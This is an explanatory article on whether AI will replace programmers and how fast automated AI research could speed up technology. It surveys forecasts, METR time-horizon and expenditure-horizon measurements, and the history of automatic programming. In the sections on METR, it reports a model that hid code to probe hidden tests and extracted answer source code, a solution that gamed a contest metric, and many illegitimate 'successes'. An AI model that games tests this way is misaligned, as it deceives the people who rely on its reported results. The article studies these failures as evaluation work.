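# Will AI Replace Human Programmers, and How Fast Would Technology Advance if AI Did the Research?

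## What is claimed, and what it would take

Programming and machine learning research are among the jobs that AI companies are working hardest to automate, starting with their own staff's work. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, collect this and similar figures and revive an old argument about where such automation could lead. Research improves AI systems, so if AI systems do the research, AI should improve faster. Since AI can work on other fields too, technology as a whole might also speed up. Estimates of the speed-up range from a modest multiple to centuries of technological progress in days.

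The argument has four links:

1. AI systems write software without human programmers.
2. AI systems do machine learning research, which means choosing ideas, running experiments and judging results as well as coding.
3. Progress in AI accelerates as a result.
4. Technology at large accelerates with it.

Each link can hold while the next one fails, and it is easy to take evidence for the first as evidence for the last.

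### Ways of not needing programmers

Even the first link is ambiguous, because a company could stop needing programmers in three quite different senses.

AI might take over writing the code while a person still decides what the program should do, divides up the work, reviews the results and sends some back for repair. Some research staff at leading AI companies already delegate all their coding, according to Chan and colleagues. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026), republished from The Economist, predicts that human coders will soon be able to do their job without writing a line. The share of code that AI writes measures only this kind of replacement, so a firm could reach 100% and still employ as many programmers as before.

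AI might complete a whole project from a human's specification. A person would say what the program is for, the system would plan, write, test and repair it on its own, and the person would judge the result. The closest measure of this is Anthropic's figure for the share of research and development work that its systems complete with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

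Or AI might decide what to build, build it and check it, with nobody reviewing. That takes more than skill. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work, so a company that stops reviewing needs some other reason to trust what it gets. Anthropic had not reached this point in autumn 2026. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the company for 11 weeks and found human researchers still in control of the process, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

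### How companies build an AI system

To see how much of AI research is programming, it helps to know how a model is made. A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers and a fixed procedure that uses them to continue a text. The numbers start out random. The training code feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. After a vast number of these adjustments, on text from much of the internet, the model can answer questions and write working programs. This stage is called pretraining.

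Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, and a single run can last three months or more. Companies use training compute to make a model, experimental compute to test ideas for the next one, and inference compute to run finished models, whether for customers or for their own research.

The ideas come from experiments. A researcher might want to change the network's design, the mix of data, or the rule for adjusting the numbers. A full-size run costs too much to use as a trial, so the researcher trains some small models with the change and some without, compares them, and estimates from the trend whether the gain will hold at full scale, which it sometimes doesn't. The changes that pass go into the next big run. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has at times called these changes "compute multipliers",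 because a good one has the same effect as owning more chips.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so, using sample answers that people write or their ratings of the model's attempts. In subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, the model makes attempts and learns from whether they succeed. Developers also write "scaffolding", software around the model that lets it run code, search files and keep working on long tasks.

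People are involved at every stage of this work, and only part of what they do is programming. The Hindustan Times article describes data scientists who work on the theory, coders who put it into practice, and systems engineers who build the infrastructure to take a toy model to production scale. Other people find or generate new training data, and safety teams check the results. Some of these tasks are awkward for a machine for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The article's example is negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

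*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives rough growth rates for comparing the contributions of better methods and more chips. Training compute for notable frontier models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a given level of ability needs about a third as much training compute as it did the year before. Post-training improvements add perhaps another threefold a year, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Together, these gains are equivalent to training compute growing more than 30-fold a year. On these figures, better methods account for somewhat more than half of the yearly doublings in effective training compute, and more chips account for the rest.

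### Where the chain can break

AI could take over coding while people continue to do the research. A system that writes flawless code on request may still be no help in choosing which experiment deserves the compute. Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap, as the share of code its systems write is far higher than the share of work they complete under light supervision. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, summarised METR's conclusion as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

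People disagree about how much that gap matters. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) discusses the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI systems now prove hard theorems, but there is very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI companies need such questions less than mathematicians do. A company wants to know whether a recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and isn't interested in theory for its own sake. Working doggedly through well-defined problems would then achieve a lot. That seems right but incomplete, because somebody still has to choose which few of a thousand plausible recipes get an expensive run.

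AI could also take over research without speeding up progress much. New ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, or there may be too little compute to test them as they come. Cotra works backwards from a doubling in the pace of AI progress and finds that even a modest acceleration needs a great deal of extra labour.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all of the extra progress, so they have to arrive more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (The growth rates from MacAskill and Moorhouse give about 2.7. Chips contribute 2.2 doublings a year and methods 3.2, so doubling the total of 5.3 means raising the methods' part to 8.5.) But researchers must test methods as well as think them up, which takes compute. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and experimental compute also grows no faster than before,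 the flow of new methods rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the required factor. Allowing for some doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra gets 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the requirement to something like 10 times, a figure she calls very uncertain. Tenfold here means that each researcher gets through ten days' work in one day, which is worth a good deal more than having ten times as many researchers.

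So a company could make its researchers ten times as fast and see AI progress merely double.

Finally, faster progress in AI may not bring equally fast progress in other technology. Chan and colleagues concede that even systems that surpass humans in general ability might not speed up technology by much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators have to approve things. MacAskill and Moorhouse are much more optimistic, but they also expect uneven gains, large in mathematics and computer science and smaller in fields where experiments are slow or costly, such as drug development and high-energy physics.

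Each link can begin before the previous one is complete, so AI can accelerate progress before it replaces programmers. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and it attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Human researchers ran the process throughout, and AI served mostly as a research assistant.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

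Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Ord (2026) uses the term about this broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, including cases where humans do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Newspapers often use a far stricter definition. The Indian Express, for example, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without any human intervention. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. It is well under way by the broad definition, but METR did not find it at Anthropic by the strict one.

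Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, distinguish this from the jump in pace they expect straight after full automation, when a company could run vastly more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress keeps accelerating after that jump depends on the returns to research effort.

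*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology or expands chip production. The software loop is the fastest because a company can use an improved model to develop its successor almost at once, whereas better chips usually have to wait years for factories to be built.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A single large jump in pace could meet this definition without any self-sustaining acceleration, while progress that feeds on itself for decades might never become fast enough to qualify. "Fast takeoff" and "FOOM" are looser names for roughly the same event. Naam (2026) doubts it in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

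Some writers envision a more extreme outcome, a "singularity". Suppose researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The next doubling would take them one year, the one after that six months, then three. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord uses "singularity" only for this mathematical feature, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, and he is not sure that anyone in the field expects it in reality. The usual view is that progress might follow such a curve for a while before reaching some limit.

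### The claim since 1965

The British mathematician I. J. Good put forward the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord points out that the argument tacitly repeats the design step, with each machine designing the next.

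Good does not say in this passage how fast the improvement would go. He also starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so he assumes the first two links. Later writers assume much less, only a system that is good at AI research, but they then have to explain how fast the improvement would go.

Computer scientists soon tried to supply one. Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Ord credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, with coining the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in 2001.

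Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a figure on the argument in 2024 in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He imagined replacing the few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory with more than 100,000 times as many automated ones. Algorithmic progress was running at about half an order of magnitude a year, and he thought automated research could deliver five or more orders of magnitude, a decade's worth, in a single year. He applied a steep discount, since the workforce grows by a factor of 100,000 and the pace by a factor of ten. His figure covers only algorithmic progress.

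In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, envisioned 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, and in January 2026 he extended the prospect to scientific and economic progress more widely, according to Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?* MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade, and in places they write of decades shrinking to "years or months".

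The September 2026 article by Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic, is about the pace of AI progress itself. They calculate that this pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI research were fully automated, returns to research effort stayed at recent estimates and nothing else slowed progress. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

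None of these authors describes the speedup as centuries of progress in days. A November 2025 statement by OpenAI mentions both days and centuries, but as measures of how long a task would take a person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*, the company expected systems that could soon do tasks that take a person "days or weeks", and admitted it had no settled view of what to make of later systems that could finish work that "would take a person centuries". A system might complete such a task without advancing technology as a whole by centuries.

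Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned of systems that can "revolutionize any field overnight", as Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports. Two months later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that automated AI research could dramatically accelerate biology, weapons and economics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes his warning of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans. That figure describes ability, and neither man gave a rate of technological progress.

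### The versions on one scale

The speed-up factor is the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier pace, divided by the number of years it actually takes. A century of progress in ten years is a factor of 10, a century in ten days is about 3,650, and two centuries in two days is about 36,500.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about a feedback loop that makes technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in under five years, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion*. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argued that AI-driven advances in mathematics during October had surpassed those of the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).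 Taken literally, that is a speedup of 120 times or more, but it covers a single month in a field that needs no laboratories, and it relies on one person's judgement of what counts as a decade's worth of progress.

| Version | What speeds up | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR's finding at Anthropic, in The Indian Express | AI progress at one company | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Chan and colleagues: a year in five weeks | AI progress | about 10 |
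| Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness: a decade in a year or less | AI progress, algorithms only | 10 or more |
| Amodei, in Techno-Science: 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10 | Biology and medicine | about 10 (5 to 20 at the extremes) |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: a century in under a decade | Technology at large | more than 10 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Future of Life Institute | Technology at large | more than 10 |
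| Christiano, in BetaKit: a decade in a month | Mathematics | more than 120 |
| A century in ten days | Technology at large | about 3,650 |

Most of the forecasts are for a speedup of about ten times. Ten is a round number, and several of the forecasters know and cite one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements would be. The forecasts also don't all refer to the same kind of progress, and AI could advance ten times faster while medicine advances only twice as fast. The total gain also depends on how long the speedup lasts, since one year at ten times the usual pace yields a decade of progress, and a century of progress would take ten years.

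MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a factor of ten by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. At a factor of 3,650, the century would fit into ten days and the crisis would last about five minutes. Any research step that now takes a year, including growing cells and building factories, would have to take under two and a half hours or become unnecessary. A training run that still took three months would last nine times as long as the compressed century. Reaching this speed would therefore take much more than strengthening whatever would produce a factor of ten, since almost every slow physical step would have to be eliminated from research.

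Tests of AI systems, studies of working programmers, reports on single projects and company records provide evidence mainly about the links on coding and research. Economic models, and work on what could limit them, address whether AI progress would then accelerate. The history of other sciences and industries provides evidence about the step to technology at large, and surveys and forecasts cover all four links.

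## Tests of AI systems on programming and research tasks

Some tests of AI systems give them programming tasks and check whether the resulting code works. SWE-bench, for some years the best-known test of this kind, takes its tasks from public software projects. Each task gives the model a real bug report or feature request, along with the project's code as it stood at the time, and the model edits the code. A program then runs a set of tests that the model hasn't seen, some of which failed until the project's developers fixed the problem. The task counts as solved if all the tests pass, and no person reviews the code.

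When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the best score was 1.96%. By 2026 the leading models scored near the top of the scale. OpenAI then audited two descendants, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and found many faulty tasks. Some hidden tests can reject a correct fix because they require a detail missing from the bug report, while others check so little that a wrong fix can pass. These faults matter more as scores rise, because a model that fails one of the last few tasks may have run into a broken test rather than a hard bug. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which of two leading models is better. But faulty tests are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 2%, since METR's separate tasks show a similar rise.

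Code that works can still be rejected. A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept and have to maintain them afterward, so they want code that other people can read and that follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR studied whether maintainers would accept solutions that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They rejected half, for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). At that rate, a model that scored 90% would have about 45% of its fixes accepted unchanged. This probably overstates the gap between models and human programmers, because humans also get work sent back and a model could revise its code if it received the reviewer's comments. But someone still has to review the code, and a benchmark score doesn't account for that work.

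### Measuring tasks in human time

A percentage score also means little outside its own benchmark, and scores near 100 leave little room to measure further improvement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from METR, proposed a different unit, the time a task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in this unit, that it completes at a given success rate.

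METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method and reports its results. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own trial runs. It runs each model six times on every task, with scaffolding, and scores the runs automatically.

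A model usually passes the short tasks and fails the long ones, with a wide band in between. METR fits a logistic curve through the results, using the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where the fit supplies *h* and *b*. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. For a probability of 80%, (*t*/*h*)^*b* has to equal 1/4, which makes the 80% horizon *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). A small *b* means that success falls off slowly as tasks get longer, and then the two horizons lie far apart.

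In practice, the 50% and 80% horizons lie far apart. METR's data file gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That implies a slope *b* of about 0.8. If the same curve held up to 99% reliability, the horizon there would be three or four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method, so this estimate only illustrates how gently the curve slopes. But the 50% horizon is the wrong measure for deciding whether to stop checking a system's work. Small failure rates also compound when steps depend on each other. As Metavert points out, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes twenty steps without an error only 36% of the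 time.

The 50% success rate that defines a model's horizon arises partly because the model can do some tasks of that length and not others, and partly because its results on the same task vary between attempts. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would have helped only with that last third.

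A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work on its own for two hours. Nor does an eight-hour horizon amount to a day of an experienced employee's work, because METR's contractors are new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and somebody who already knew the code might need much less time. Each task must also be a single, connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task.

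### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The best models of early 2024, GPT-4's generation, managed about four minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. Metavert lists these values for later models, from the copy of METR's data file that it read in October 2026:

| Model and release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
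|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
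| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

The table is a poor guide to ranking models with similar horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, and the intervals overlap. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. These uncertainties are far too small to explain the growth from two seconds to many hours.

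The rate of growth is more disputed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the original estimate, that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. According to Metavert, METR's later fit to models released after 2023 puts the doubling time at 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. The two figures are compatible because they cover different years, but forecasts for 2027 and 2028 that rest on this trend depend heavily on which one they use. Doubling every seven months makes the horizon about 3.3 times as long after one year and 35 times as long after three. Doubling every 129 days makes it about seven times as long after one year and about 360 times as long after three.

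A shorter doubling time could mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but it could also mean that companies have put more effort into training models on tasks like METR's. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, as it can in METR's tasks. In the 2025 paper, METR also compared different curves for the whole period since 2019, and steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, the kind that ends in a singularity. The data for that comparison ended in March 2025, before most of the growth in the table, so it can't rule out a later change.

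*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, criticizes the chart for containing so little data. METR had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were. The topics of the tasks are public, so a company could train towards them, perhaps without meaning to. The post also argues that the horizon may add little to the plain percentage of tasks a model solves, because the hours on the vertical axis come partly from METR's assumptions about how success falls as tasks get longer. This second criticism seems fair for any single model, but it is weaker against a trend that runs through many models and several orders of magnitude.

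### Too few long tasks, and a model that cheated

The shortage of data gets worse as the models get better. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took the contractors eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, but that was enough for only a few months. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval for that model runs from about one working day to about seven.

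Building more tasks is slow because somebody has to be able to do each one. METR times tasks by having professionals attempt them, and each attempt takes about an hour for a one-hour task and a month for a one-month task. Failed attempts don't count towards the timing.

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual scaffolding. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

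METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (with an interval of 5 to 40). Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. When METR excluded the cheating runs, it got 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. The top of that interval is almost six years of work at 2,000 hours a year. The interval is so wide because the model had cheated on several of the long tasks that provide most of the information, and excluding those runs left METR with no data for those tasks.

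The values from one set of runs differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on whether cheating counts as failure. Counting it as failure seems right for judging whether AI can replace programmers, since an employer who asked for working software has no use for a copied answer key.

As a measure of ability, though, 11.3 hours is probably too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. METR itself doesn't treat any of the three numbers as robust. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

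The problem extends beyond GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Metavert, METR's review of tasks longer than eight hours found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. Automatic scoring therefore overstates models' performance most on long tasks, which are also the fewest in the suite.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. A 40-hour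 week is a little more than twice the spring figure for Claude Mythos Preview, so the new result fits the earlier trend, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

### Improving a training run

AI research involves more than writing software to a specification. Some tests come closer to it by using agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. The agent is given some training code and asked to improve the training. RE-Bench (2024) consists of research engineering problems of this sort. Agents did better than human experts under short time limits and worse under long ones, and PaperBench (2025) showed the same pattern.

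In July 2026, METR (2026) turned this pattern into a measure called the expenditure horizon. When a person and an agent each have the same amount of money to spend on improving something, the agent makes quick gains and then slows down, while the person starts slowly but keeps making progress. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the person catches up.

An AI agent can beat a person on a $1,000 budget and lose on a $10,000 budget, because running the agent ten times doesn't necessarily achieve ten times as much. METR compares this to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the low branches, it picks them bare on the first run, so paying for more runs adds very little, whereas a person can still climb to the higher branches.

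METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants publish their code, and each new record builds on the previous one. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest is tiny by industrial standards, but it produced Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training that developers have since adopted widely.

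To estimate the human effort involved, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants about six of their records. The six records took about 140 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates of the effort behind the other records, and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,500 in wages. One contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and most of the contestants' time went into ideas that failed.

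For the AI side, METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 H100s for experiments, and started them from a record set in March 2026. METR chose a recent record because agents it had started from a much older one had already learned some of the later improvements from their training data.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no speedup. Their logs showed gains, but these disappeared when METR timed the results again. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will select lucky runs. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. METR estimated that $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

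The comparison somewhat favors humans because their figure covers only wages, while experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs. METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of that spending, but making the agents cheaper would not have improved their best result. The bigger uncertainty is the cost of human progress. The horizon for Opus 4.8 is $3,300 if a 1% improvement costs $2,500 in wages, but it falls to $120 if the improvement costs $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

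METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review what the two best models had done. He would have merged about 70% of their ideas, which accounted for roughly 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds in the training data, which the model had arrived at by measuring what took time in each step. He rejected others as brittle. One version stopped training at the first check that reached the target accuracy, which improves the contest result without making training more efficient. He called most of the rest "fiddling with knobs", useful in this contest but not much help for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings.

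On this evidence, the agents had not yet automated even a small and unusually measurable part of AI research. But METR tested agents working alone, and people working with agents might do much better than either. The models are also no longer the newest, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* suggests that the latest generation could change this result. If a future agent keeps improving the code as steadily as people do, the two curves will never cross and there will be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened across all of AI research, it would count as automation by many companies' definitions.

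In another note from the same month, METR (2026) argues more generally that a system's benchmark score means little without the budget spent to achieve it, unless extra spending barely changes the score.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI tests its models on research tasks from inside the company, which should be closer to actual research than any public contest. It combines several of these tests into a self-improvement index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the index, compared with 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI. The tasks include finding faults in research systems, speeding up the low-level code that runs on graphics chips, improving training recipes, running machine learning experiments and helping to improve another model.

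The 16-point jump is large for successive models, but it is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. So 57.9% doesn't mean that the model passes 57.9% of the tasks, let alone that OpenAI has automated 57.9% of its research. The index also doesn't show whether the improved model would be better at producing the next improvement, which a feedback loop requires. Huxiu mentions another benchmark, AI4AI-Bench, on which most agents still didn't change the core learning algorithm. This seems very similar to the adjusting of settings in the speedrun.

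The research-debugging tasks are easier to interpret because they come with a human comparison. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A model may therefore have a horizon of a work week on METR's tasks and still fail at a shorter job inside a real research system. These results are compatible because METR's contractors and the models both start without prior context on self-contained tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own systems.

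Naam emphasizes this difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that figures from real work at OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than METR's chart, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart would predict. He traces the problem to how people build benchmarks, since a test that a program can mark has to be fairly clearly defined, unlike most real work.

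### Work that a program can't mark

METR's results support part of Naam's argument. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. This gap may persist for a while because companies use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks where success is quick and easy to check. Evaluators prefer to test models on such tasks for the same reason. Good scores on these tasks are evidence of skill, but only in the kind of work that models have practiced most.

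The November update was also meant to test more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

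Of these two failures, the one in designing evaluations matters more for AI research. A company can build a better model without being any good at philosophy, but its researchers need evaluations to know whether the new model is better and in what respects. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish between narrow and broad abilities for this reason. AI might get very good at optimising whatever AI researchers can measure, but improve much less at other valuable work. It might even get good at only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, and then the missing kinds would hold up the whole process.

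Chan and colleagues think AI research is unusually well suited to automation, since nearly all of it happens on computers and it has many clear measures of success. They also cite a result that suggests AI systems can exercise some research judgment. In some situations, these systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, which is close to picking a few recipes out of a thousand for an expensive run. A company can train a model to make such predictions using records of past experiments, because those experiments show whether each idea worked. But similar records are much harder to assemble for questions such as which evaluation is worth designing, where people first have to agree on what would count as a good answer.

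## Studies of programmers who work with AI

Benchmarks leave out most of what surrounds code at work, such as the people who decide what to build, the old code it has to fit into, and the customers who may never use it. Studies of working programmers include at least some of this. Programmers have also been automating parts of their own job since the 1950s, so there is a record of what happened to them when the automation worked.

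### Automatic programming before AI

The first programmers wrote out a computer's instructions one by one. In 1954 John Backus's group at IBM proposed a system in which a scientist would write something close to ordinary algebra, and a program called a compiler would translate it into machine instructions. The group called the system FORTRAN and predicted in a preliminary report that it would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". IBM released FORTRAN in 1957. People often say it shortened programs by a factor of about 20, and by April 1958 more than half of the 26 computer centres in one survey used it for most of their problems.

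Compilers have written almost all machine code for decades, so programming would already count as almost fully automated if the right measure were the share of code that a machine writes. But "coding" came to mean writing the text that goes into the compiler. The computer scientist David Parnas complained in 1985 that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the one in use at the time.

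In 1981 a small British company sold a program called The Last One. The user chose from menus to describe what a new program should do, and The Last One wrote it in BASIC, a simple programming language. The name came from the idea that nobody would have to write another program after it. It could handle straightforward business applications but had little effect on the profession.

The number of programmers in the United States grew from thousands in the mid-1950s to hundreds of thousands by the early 1980s, and the country had about 1.9 million software developers and testers in 2024. Each tool made programs cheaper, and people wanted far more programs at the lower price.

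I don't think this record helps much with forecasting, though. Every earlier tool left the hard part of the job to a person. A compiler, for example, needs someone to write an exact description of the computation. A language model can start from a vague request and fill in the missing details itself.

### Brooks's argument

In 1986, Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, predicted that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. His essay "No Silver Bullet" explains why by dividing programming into two parts. The essential part is working out the design, meaning what data the program keeps, how the data relate and what should happen in every case. The accidental part is expressing that design in a programming language and getting it to run.

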